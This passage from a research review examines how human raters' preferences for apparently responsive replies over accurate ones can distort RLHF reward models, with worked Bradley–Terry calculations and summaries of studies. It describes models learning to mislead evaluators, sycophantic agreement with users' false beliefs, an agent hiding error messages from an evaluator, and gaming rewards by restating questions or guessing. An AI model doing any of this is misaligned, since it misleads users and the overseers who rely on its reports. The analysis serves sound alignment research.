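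| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the fact was in dispute. Some of the apparent preference for agreement in the earlier study was therefore probably a preference for accuracy. But a preference for accuracy doesn't explain why Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

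The datasets also differ on high-stakes claims. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. Anthropic hired raters to imagine they had written the request, while Arena's voters had written their own. People may find it harder to reward a correction when they are the ones being corrected. The two groups also saw different prompts and replies, so we can't be sure that this explains the difference.

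### Direct answers in newer preference data

The studies so far looked for features that the researchers had chosen in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that finds features automatically. It converts each of two replies into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network learns 32 features and uses a few of them to describe each difference, and a language model puts each feature into words. The researchers then test which features predict raters' choices between replies of equal length.

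They applied this to seven datasets. Two features consistently helped a reply win: a direct, on-topic answer and structured formatting, such as lists. In Community Alignment, being direct and on topic raised a reply's chance of winning by 36 percentage points.

In the same dataset, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain this, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. This is a milder case than the octopus reply, because the rest of the answer was presumably on topic, but raters still disliked the digression.

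These results don't show that relevance matters more than accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers. They expected correctness to dominate raters' choices on such prompts, and they doubted their method could detect correctness.

Movva and colleagues' method also worked from the replies alone. A reply can't show whether it fits a question that isn't given, so what they call "on-topic" may be closer to apparent responsiveness. Adding the prompts hardly improved their predictions on average. The improvement was larger for Anthropic's data, where a measure of predictive accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Raters may pay little attention to how well a reply fits the prompt, or most replies may fit well enough for it not to matter. Movva and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the prompt can usually be inferred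 from the reply. For example, a reply that includes "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes the question fairly clear.

One feature from Chatbot Arena comes close to comparing a responsive falsehood with an unhelpful truth. In some pairs, one reply claimed it could generate images and the other admitted it couldn't. The claim was probably false for most of these models, and voters could see that no picture had appeared. Replies that made the claim were about 3 points less likely to win, a small difference that may not be meaningful. If anything, voters preferred the honest reply, even though it didn't help them. This suggests that people don't always reward a reply for looking like an answer when they can easily tell it's false. However, the feature descriptions are approximate, and the honest reply was still on topic.

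### When raters reward a reply that avoids the question

Raters don't always prefer the more responsive reply, even when they can easily judge responsiveness. In Anthropic's data, raters were 14 points less likely to choose replies that went along with violent or illegal requests than replies that refused. They didn't favor evasion in general, though. On other prompts, they were also 14 points less likely to choose a reply that expressed uncertainty or deflected than one that answered directly.

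Chatbot Arena's voters reacted the opposite way to harmful requests. A refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. When they checked the strongest examples, they found that the losing reply was usually a correct refusal of a toxic request, while the winning reply often contained unsafe material. Someone who types such a request into a public website presumably wants an answer, whereas a rater hired by a company may consider whether the company's model should give one.

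Anthropic's raters could therefore put another concern ahead of responsiveness when they noticed it and thought it mattered. Harm is often easy to notice because the request itself may reveal it. Factual errors usually aren't easy to notice, which may be one reason raters punish them less.

### An experiment that would settle the off-topic comparison

Hosking and colleagues have published their data, so the distractor pairs could provide a quick first test. Somebody could find the pairs in which the relevant reply was wrong on its main point and the misplaced reply was accurate, and see which reply raters scored higher. There may not be many such pairs, and the data don't show whether the raters knew about the error.

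A proper experiment would use questions with settled answers. For each, researchers would write a false reply that addresses the question and a true reply that doesn't, like the orbit and octopus replies. The two should match in length, polish and confidence, since each can affect a rater's choice. Fact-checkers would confirm that one is false and the other true.

The researchers would then show a randomly chosen half of the raters a short note with the correct answer before they read the replies. They would do this instead of simply analysing the raters who already knew the answer, because those people might also be more careful or more interested in facts, and either could affect their choices. Afterwards, all the raters would say whether each reply was true and whether it addressed the question, so that the researchers could check that the note had worked.

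Raters should have to pick one of the two replies, and then say separately whether they would accept either of them. Otherwise many would sensibly reject both, as NVIDIA's guidelines allow, and the experiment would lose their choices. About 400 independent choices in each group would be enough to estimate the share who pick the false reply to within 5 percentage points. If each rater judged several pairs, the researchers would need more choices.

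Suppose the orbit reply won 90% of the time without the note saying it was false, and 40% with it. Raters would mostly have been choosing it because they believed it, and better fact-checking would fix much of the problem. If it still won 90% with the note, raters would be knowingly putting relevance ahead of accuracy. Some questions should cover topics like medicine doses, where knowingly choosing the false answer would be a clear mistake.

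The same experiment could include near misses, such as the solstice reply, which answers "when" instead of "why". Raters would compare it with the tilted-axis reply, and half of them would first have to say whether each reply answers the question. If that half chose the tilted-axis reply much more often than the other raters did, the other raters probably hadn't noticed the switch.

The evidence suggests that raters without the note would strongly prefer the orbit reply to the octopus reply, because raters quickly reject replies to the wrong prompt but often take longer to spot errors. It is much harder to predict what raters would do if they knew the orbit reply was false.

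## How could a preference for apparent responsiveness distort a reward model?

A reward model learns to predict which reply raters will choose, so it gives too little weight to faults that raters often miss. In the studies above, raters missed a much larger share of factual errors than of off-topic replies. A reward model trained on such choices should undervalue accuracy compared with relevance, and a language model trained to maximize its scores might score higher by seeming to answer the question than by being accurate.

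The second half of that argument is harder to establish than the first, which is arithmetic. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training made wrong answers more convincing to people, but a later critique found serious faults in their training setup.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

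P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies to it, and r(x,A) is the score the reward model gives reply A. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

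Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

Σ means adding up the term after it for every comparison in the preference data, n is the number of comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the comparison adds 2.13. Confident predictions that the rater contradicted therefore add the most to the sum, whether or not the chosen reply is true.

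Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that this is an unusual use of the formula. Statisticians have used it to rank sports teams, which play each other many times. Chatbot Arena similarly ranks language models using an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In the data for a reward model, a reply typically appears in just one comparison, so the model has to rely on features that many replies share and apply what it learns to replies it has never seen. Being on topic and sounding sure are both such features, but whether a reply is true is harder to tell from its text.

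### Careless raters and raters who miss the same thing

Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each reply has a fixed true value, which each rater sees with some personal deviation. The rater picks reply A over reply B if A's value plus the deviation for A is greater than the same sum for B. If the difference between the two deviations is random, centred on zero and follows a logistic distribution (a type of bell-shaped curve), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore accounts for ordinary disagreement between raters, which doesn't bias the scores.

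Outright carelessness does somewhat more harm. Suppose raters click the reply they didn't mean to pick 10% of the time, whatever the replies say. A true gap of 1 would look like 0.78, a gap of 2 like 1.42, and a gap of 3 like 1.83, so the gaps shrink but keep their order. Voting also helps, because if three such raters all meant to pick the same reply, the majority would click the other one only about 3% of the time.

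Missed factual errors don't cancel out in this way, because a missed error always helps the false reply. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Majority voting can increase it. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least two notice it is only 22%.

Tiredness could add noise if raters start clicking at random, or a bias in favour of plausible falsehoods if they stop looking things up. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that sustained strain changes what raters reward.

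### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply gains 3 points for addressing the question and loses 2 for a factual error the rater notices, and that raters notice 30% of errors. Would they choose the correct tilted-axis reply or the incorrect orbit reply?

The 30% who notice the error see a gap of 2 and choose the correct reply 88% of the time. The other 70% see no difference and split evenly. The correct reply's overall share is

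0.3 × σ(2) + 0.7 × σ(0) = 0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.614

or about 61%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 61% corresponds to a gap of 0.47. An error that would cost 2 points if everyone noticed it therefore appears to cost less than half a point.

Now put the orbit reply against the accurate but off-topic octopus reply. Raters who notice the error see a gap of 3 − 2 = 1 in favour of the orbit reply, and the rest see a gap of 3:

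0.3 × σ(1) + 0.7 × σ(3) = 0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.953 = 0.886

The orbit reply wins about 89% of the time, an apparent gap of 2.05. If raters noticed every error, it would be 1.

Suppose also that half of raters notice that the solstice reply switches from "why" to "when" and give it none of the 3 points for relevance, while the other half give it all 3. There are then six possible comparisons.

| Winner and loser | Winner's share | Apparent gap | Gap if raters noticed every fault |
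|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted axis over orbit | 61% | 0.47 | 2 |
| Orbit over octopus | 89% | 2.05 | 1 |
| Tilted axis over octopus | 95% | 3.00 | 3 |
| Tilted axis over solstice | 73% | 0.98 | 3 |
| Orbit over solstice | 64% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Solstice over octopus | 73% | 0.98 | 0 |

The solstice reply gains the most from what raters miss. It trails the correct answer by less than a point instead of 3, and it beats the octopus reply, although raters who noticed the switch would think the two equally useless. (That last assumption is harsh, since the solstice reply is at least about the seasons.)

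No set of four scores can reproduce all six gaps. The tilted-axis reply leads the orbit reply by 0.47, and the orbit reply leads the octopus reply by 2.05. Those gaps add up to 2.52, but raters' choices between the tilted-axis and octopus replies imply a gap of 3. Adding the gaps through the solstice reply instead gives just under 2, which is even further from 3. The formula assumes that all raters see the same underlying values, but here some have noticed a fault and others haven't.

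Training has to settle on a compromise. If the data contain equal numbers of all six comparisons, these are the scores that make the loss smallest, with the octopus reply set at 0:

| Reply | Score if raters noticed every fault | Score the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted axis | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Orbit | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Solstice | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Octopus | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores still predict raters' choices to within about 5 percentage points in every comparison, so a developer who tested only how well the reward model predicts those choices would find little wrong with it.

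The learned scores also rank the correct reply first. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because the best reply stays the same if the scores change but their order doesn't. By that standard, missed errors have done no damage so far.

The ranking can change when replies differ in more than one way. Suppose the correct reply opens with a long caveat that makes it seem 0.8 points less relevant than the false orbit reply. Raters who notice the error still prefer the correct reply by 1.2 points, but the others now prefer the orbit reply by 0.8. Raters then choose the correct reply only 45% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices will score the orbit reply higher.

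The example also treats all errors as equally hard to spot. Suppose every rater notices the same three errors in ten and misses the other seven. The overall percentages stay the same, but a capable reward model could learn to tell the two kinds apart, taking 2 points off for obvious errors and nothing for subtle ones. Training against that score would remove the errors raters catch and leave the rest.

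### What training does with the score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers optimise a language model against a flawed score. In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model results in

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Each extra point multiplies a reply's odds by e^β.

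Let us apply this formula to the scores from the example, with β = 1. Suppose the model, before training, answers questions like the one about the seasons correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 50%, and with a near miss 20%. If raters noticed every fault, training would raise the share of correct answers to 79%. With the scores the reward model actually learns, that share rises to 45%, and the share of wrong answers falls only from 50% to 46%.

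In this case, a low weight on accuracy wastes most of the possible improvement, but it doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. Accuracy falls only if the model can also raise its score in a way that conflicts with being right.

Apparent responsiveness is a plausible target for a model to exploit because it is easy to increase. A new opening sentence that restates the question and reuses its terms might raise a reply's apparent relevance by a fifth of its full value, or 0.6 points, which is more than the 0.47 the model would gain by correcting the reply's only error. The model can also write that sentence without knowing the subject, but it must have learned the right fact to correct the error.

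Guessing can score higher in the same way. Suppose raters give "I don't know" 2 of the 3 points for relevance, because it is honest and on topic. A guess gets all 3, minus the penalty if it is wrong. If the penalty were 2 points, guessing would score higher on average than admitting ignorance only when the guess was more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is 0.47, even a wrong guess scores 2.53, so guessing always scores higher.

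These steps are arguments, and none of the calculations shows that models learn to restate questions or guess. There is better evidence for the rater behaviour that the arguments assume, mainly from Hosking and colleagues and Movva and colleagues.

Researchers have tested the link between score and behaviour for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

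They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and reduced it on the others. The same procedure can therefore make answers more or less truthful, depending on whether truthful replies score higher, as they did on most prompts.

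Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, training increases a behaviour exactly when the score tends to give more weight to replies that show it. The proof holds for any behaviour, including guesses and near misses. Their experiment covers neither, and it doesn't trace the reward models' scores back to errors by particular raters.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper, considers evaluators who can't see everything a model does. In one example, an AI agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely enough to hide error messages, training rewards the agent for hiding them. In another, the evaluator is too suspicious of logs with little output, so the agent learns to produce long ones that the evaluator would rather not read. A reply full of statements about how it addresses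 the question would be the equivalent of the long log. Both examples are deliberately simple constructions, not observations of trained models.

### Did training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In the story task, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Then 35 human evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged whether its choice was right. They had three minutes to decide and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

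Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

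| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

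The answers hardly became more accurate. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiment. In the story task, the rise was smaller partly because this reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which Wen and colleagues counted as not accepting the answer.

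Some of the changes after training look like gains in apparent responsiveness. Both the original and the trained story models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer it was meant to support. One evaluator described a false argument from the trained model as "relevant and logical". After training, the programming model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of its programs passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. We would expect this if training removed only the errors that people catch.

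But every answer in the experiment was an attempt at the question, so the results are evidence about errors people missed, not about how they weigh relevance against truth.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also seriously criticised the training set-up after examining the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). During training, the story model was given fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

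Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. With the original set-up, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore doesn't explain the whole difference from the original result.

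Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as deliberate, because real evaluators face the same constraint, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

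The critique undermines the claim that standard training produces models like these, but not the finding that people with the story in front of them accepted more false answers after training. A reward model without access to the story is like a group of raters who notice none of the errors, so it can reward only how an answer looks. When the reward model could check the answer, training made the model more accurate. Most real raters catch some errors and miss others, and how much they distort training probably depends on how many they catch.

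### Is a strong weight on relevance a mistake?

A strong weight on relevance is mostly correct, because people who ask a question want an answer to it. In the worked example, comparing the tilted-axis and octopus replies gives relevance its proper value of 3. The orbit reply's lead over the octopus reply is inflated only because raters miss errors. If developers responded by rewarding relevance less, they would get more octopus replies, and the orbit reply would be just as convincing. Helping raters check facts would be a better remedy.

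Plainly off-topic replies may also be too rare to matter. Training changes how often a model gives the replies it already produces, so a preference against off-topic replies has little effect if the model hardly ever gives them. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a behaviour changes in proportion to p(1 − p), other things being equal, where p is the share of the model's original replies that show it. This value is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the effect is about 25 times smaller for the rarer behaviour. If off-topic replies are that rare, an inflated preference for the orbit reply over the octopus reply makes almost no difference to what the model says. Undervaluing the tilted-axis reply compared with the orbit or solstice replies matters much more, because models give wrong answers and near misses more often.

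Figures for how often model replies go off topic are hard to find. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used Grice's maxims to audit about 1.1 million replies by three fairly small open models to questions from Reddit. One of these, the maxim of relation, requires replies to be relevant. The paper shows how often replies broke it only in a chart, by country, and gives no overall rate. In its ranking of the models on relation, Llama 3.1 8B came last in all 21 groups of questions and Gemma 3 12B came first in 16.

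An overall rate from this audit wouldn't be much use anyway. An AI judge made the decisions, and of the two people who checked 150 of its verdicts on relation, one agreed with only 51% and the other with only 73%. The definition is also broad. A reply that answers the question and then adds something the user hadn't asked about could break the maxim, so the rate would be closer to a measure of digression than a count of octopus replies.

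The older figures from Hosking and colleagues have a similar problem. Their own checks found that 10.2% of ordinary replies went off topic in some way, but the sample was small and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models probably go completely off topic much less often than that. Near misses could still be fairly common, and neither project counted them separately.

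## Do trained reward models check that an answer fits the question?

Reward models use the prompt, but often less than they should. In two studies, reward models trained in the ordinary way did about as well as guessing on a set of reply pairs in which the worse reply is often a polished answer to a different instruction. Adding replies written for other prompts to the training data raised one model's accuracy from 52% to 66%. This is only a partial fix, because the added examples don't train the model to prefer true replies to false ones.

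A reward model can misjudge relevance by overvaluing signs of it, so that a false reply scores higher for restating the question. It can also make the opposite mistake, largely ignoring the prompt and scoring the reply on features such as length and polish. It could do both, for example by rewarding the opening "The reason is that" regardless of the question.

### How a prompt swap works

Suppose we give a reward model the tilted-axis and octopus replies twice, first with the prompt "Why does Earth have seasons?" and then with "How many hearts does an octopus have?" If its scores depend on the prompt as they should, the tilted-axis reply scores higher the first time and the octopus reply scores higher the second. If the prompt doesn't affect its scores, the same reply scores higher both times by the same margin.

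To find out whether a reward model overvalues signs of relevance, we keep the prompt the same and change the reply. Adding "Here is why Earth has seasons" to the start of the false reply about Earth's orbit doesn't make it more correct, so the score should hardly change. If the score rises, we can try "Here is how many hearts an octopus has" instead. If that sentence raises the score just as much, the reward model is rewarding the phrasing; otherwise, it is matching the reply's words to the prompt's.

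Comparing a single reply's score under two prompts can be misleading. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding any amount to every score for that prompt doesn't affect training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that these amounts carry over into swap tests. If every reply to the seasons question gets 5 extra points, the octopus reply may score higher there than under a question about octopuses. The extra points cancel out if we compare the gap between two replies' scores.

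### Why training can leave the prompt out

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They replaced each prompt with random others from the same dataset and had the model score the replies again. The gaps between the paired replies' scores stayed centred on their original values.

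They attribute this to the preference data, in which a pair of replies normally appears with only one prompt. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning any feature of the replies that correlates with being chosen, without comparing them with the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add that both replies in a pair are normally on topic, so the data contain no cases where ignoring the prompt leads to an obvious mistake.

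A random prompt makes both replies irrelevant, though, so a reward model that still prefers one isn't clearly wrong. If someone asks about octopuses, a clear account of the seasons and a garbled one are equally useless, but we could still call the garbled one worse. A more demanding test uses a prompt that should reverse the preference.

Mao and colleagues built training data like this from a public preference dataset. For half of the records, they added an instruction to the prompt to make the reply as long, or as short, as possible. They picked whichever instruction made the losing reply the right one, and switched the labels. A reward model that used the prompt properly could learn both the original preferences and the reversed ones. But a small reward model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original records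 alone. It had learned the reversed preferences and applied them to prompts that didn't mention length. (Both scores are close to guessing, so this is a demonstration of the problem and not a measure of its size in good reward models.)

### Splitting a score into two parts

Mao and colleagues also worked out a way to measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt. They write it as a sum:

total gap = prompt-related gap + prompt-free gap

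The prompt-free gap is the same for every prompt. They choose its value so that, once it is subtracted, the reward model has no overall preference between the two replies:

average over prompts of σ(total gap − prompt-free gap) = 1/2

Here σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability, as in the previous section.

For example, suppose a reward model scores the tilted-axis reply 3 points higher than the solstice reply when the question is why Earth has seasons, and 1 point lower when the question is when the seasons begin. If these are the only two prompts and they count equally, the prompt-free gap is 1. Subtracting it leaves +2 and −2, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%, averaging 50%. The model scores the tilted-axis reply 1 point higher on average, perhaps because it is more detailed, and the question moves the gap 2 points up or down from there.

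With real data, the average weights each prompt by how likely it was to produce those two replies. A computer finds the prompt-free gap by trying a value, checking whether the average is above or below a half, and adjusting the value.

Averaging each reply's score over all prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could then decide the result. In Mao and colleagues' example, one reply scores a million points on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while the other reply scores 1 on those remaining prompts. The first reply averages 1,000 and the second about 1, even though the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no single prompt can dominate the average in this way.

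The method assumes that a score is the sum of a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part, which may not be true of every reward model. Mao and colleagues therefore use the prompt-free part to choose which pairs to train on, rather than using the prompt-related part as a standalone score.

### Deleting the question and replacing it

Deleting the question altogether seems like a similar test to swapping it, but the results can be very different. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did both with reward models for mathematics, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and not from raters' preferences. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. These are the percentages of correct answers with eight solutions to choose from, averaged over four sets of problems:

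| Reward model | Without a reward model | Real question | Question deleted | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the question deleted, the reward models still gave about 60% to 90% of the improvement they gave with the real question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is consistent, and little on the problem it is meant to solve. However, a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and names the quantity it is calculating, so deleting the question doesn't remove much information. Movva and colleagues suspected that the same is true of ordinary chat replies.

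When the question was replaced with one from another problem, three of the four reward models did no better than using no reward model. Xu and colleagues see this as further evidence that reward models assess consistency without understanding the problem. But we would also expect this result from a reward model that checks whether a solution fits the question. All eight solutions are wrong for the question shown, so the choice among them should be close to random. In this respect, the mathematics models did better than QRM-Llama3-8B, whose preferences hardly changed when the prompt did.

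Xu and colleagues also changed only the numbers in a question, which turns a correct solution into something like a near miss. This changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on school-level problems. They measured how much the scores changed but not in which direction, so we can't be sure that the scores fell. Even if they did, matching numbers is easier than recognising that an explanation of "when" doesn't answer "why".

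### What newer reward models do

Reward models released since then make some use of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several on 378 prompts from an NVIDIA dataset, each with four replies that people had rated for helpfulness. For each prompt, they averaged each model's scores for the four replies and compared the result with the average human rating. With the real prompts, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the reward model. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores barely indicated which prompts had received good replies. However, an instruction that fits none of the replies is unusual input and may have disrupted the scores in other ways.

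They also measured how much scores fell when a reply appeared under the wrong prompt. The reward model whose scores fell most wasn't the best at picking out helpful replies. When each reward model selected the top 30% of all the replies, the average rating of this model's selection was less than 0.1 below that of the best model's, on a scale from 0 to 4. Rejecting replies to the wrong prompt is a minimum requirement, and a reward model can do it very well without being a good judge of helpfulness.

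Small details of the prompt can affect the score too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test that changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt and kept the reply the same. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored replies higher with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.15 means the higher-scored option is preferred 54% of the time. The same model gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person, so sensitivity to the prompt isn't always desirable.

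The benchmark *RMGAP* (May 2026) includes prompts that should change which reply a reward model prefers. Each item has four replies in different styles and four prompts, each asking for a different one of those styles. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four replies in the same order, so it would pick the right reply for one prompt in four and be right in half of all two-way comparisons.

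Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% and a related model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 68.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older Skywork model. Reward models that ignored the prompt would score much lower, but these models still make many mistakes. All four replies are about the right subject, though, so the benchmark tests whether a reply suits the request, not whether it answers the question.

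### Training on replies to other prompts

The most direct remedy for a reward model that ignores the prompt is to train it on examples where ignoring the prompt gives the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues made these from existing preference data, without hiring any raters:

1. For each prompt, take its own two replies and four replies from two other randomly chosen prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own replies with each of the four outsiders, which gives eight new pairs. The prompt's own reply always wins.
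3. Pair the outsiders with one another, which gives six more. These are all ties.

This would have added 14 pairs for every original one. Many would have been too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. About a third of the pairs met this threshold, and the training data grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

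Mao and colleagues instead updated the reward model at each training step only on pairs with a small prompt-free gap. A large gap means that the reward model already scores one reply higher for reasons unrelated to the question, so they put those pairs back to try again later. They compared this method with ordinary training and with Liu and colleagues' method, using 300,000 pairs.

Both groups tested their reward models on RewardBench, where random guessing would score 50%. Its "Chat Hard" category is the most relevant here because most of its pairs, including the near misses, come from LLMBar.

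| Study | Training method | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Ordinary | 51.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Replies to other prompts | 65.6% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary | 50% | 78% | 72% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Replies to other prompts | 56% | 82% | 77% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Small prompt-free gaps first | 59% | 89% | 82% |

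Random replies help with near misses, which is surprising because a random reply is much more like the octopus reply than the solstice reply. They probably help because they reduce what a reward model gains by favouring length and formatting. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen replies were longer than the rejected ones. The new pairs include many long, well-formatted replies that are rejected because they belong to another prompt.

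In Liu and colleagues' study, the method lowered reasoning scores by four points and required more than three times as much training data. They suggest reasoning scores fell because mathematics and programming depend less on superficial features to begin with. The method may not generally lower reasoning scores, since they improved when Mao and colleagues tried it.

A language model trained with the new reward model also improved. Its win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare replies with GPT-4's and adjusts for length. The average length of its replies fell from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

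NVIDIA's 2024 reward models, described earlier, scored higher than any of these, getting about 85% on the same Chat Hard pairs without either remedy. This suggests that careful ratings and a larger model can also produce much of the improvement. RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, has separate categories for factuality and staying on topic, which are more informative for our question than an overall average.

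### When looking relevant is enough

Most evidence that signs of relevance can sway a language model comes from models answering questions, not from reward models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a language model extracts from two real web pages, one supporting each answer, and told it to use only that text. They paired each extract with at least five opposing extracts, in both orders, and measured its win rate, which is how often the model's answer agreed with it.

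They then edited the extracts that supported "yes". One edit added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself to the top. The control edit added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Stating the question raised the win rate substantially compared with the control, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the extract to sound more objective made no difference or lowered the win rate.

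The control is shorter and comes at the end, so some of the effect could be due to the added sentence's length or position. The models are also old, and the strongest may have been less affected, since extracts closer in meaning to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. The effect may not carry over to AI judges either, because when Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing an extract was, the ratings had little connection with which extracts won.

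Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this on reward models. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen replies in their training data. They then trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with the extra pairs. To test the models, they put the phrase before randomly chosen new replies and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64 replies. The model trained with the extra pairs was less likely to pick replies because of the phrase.

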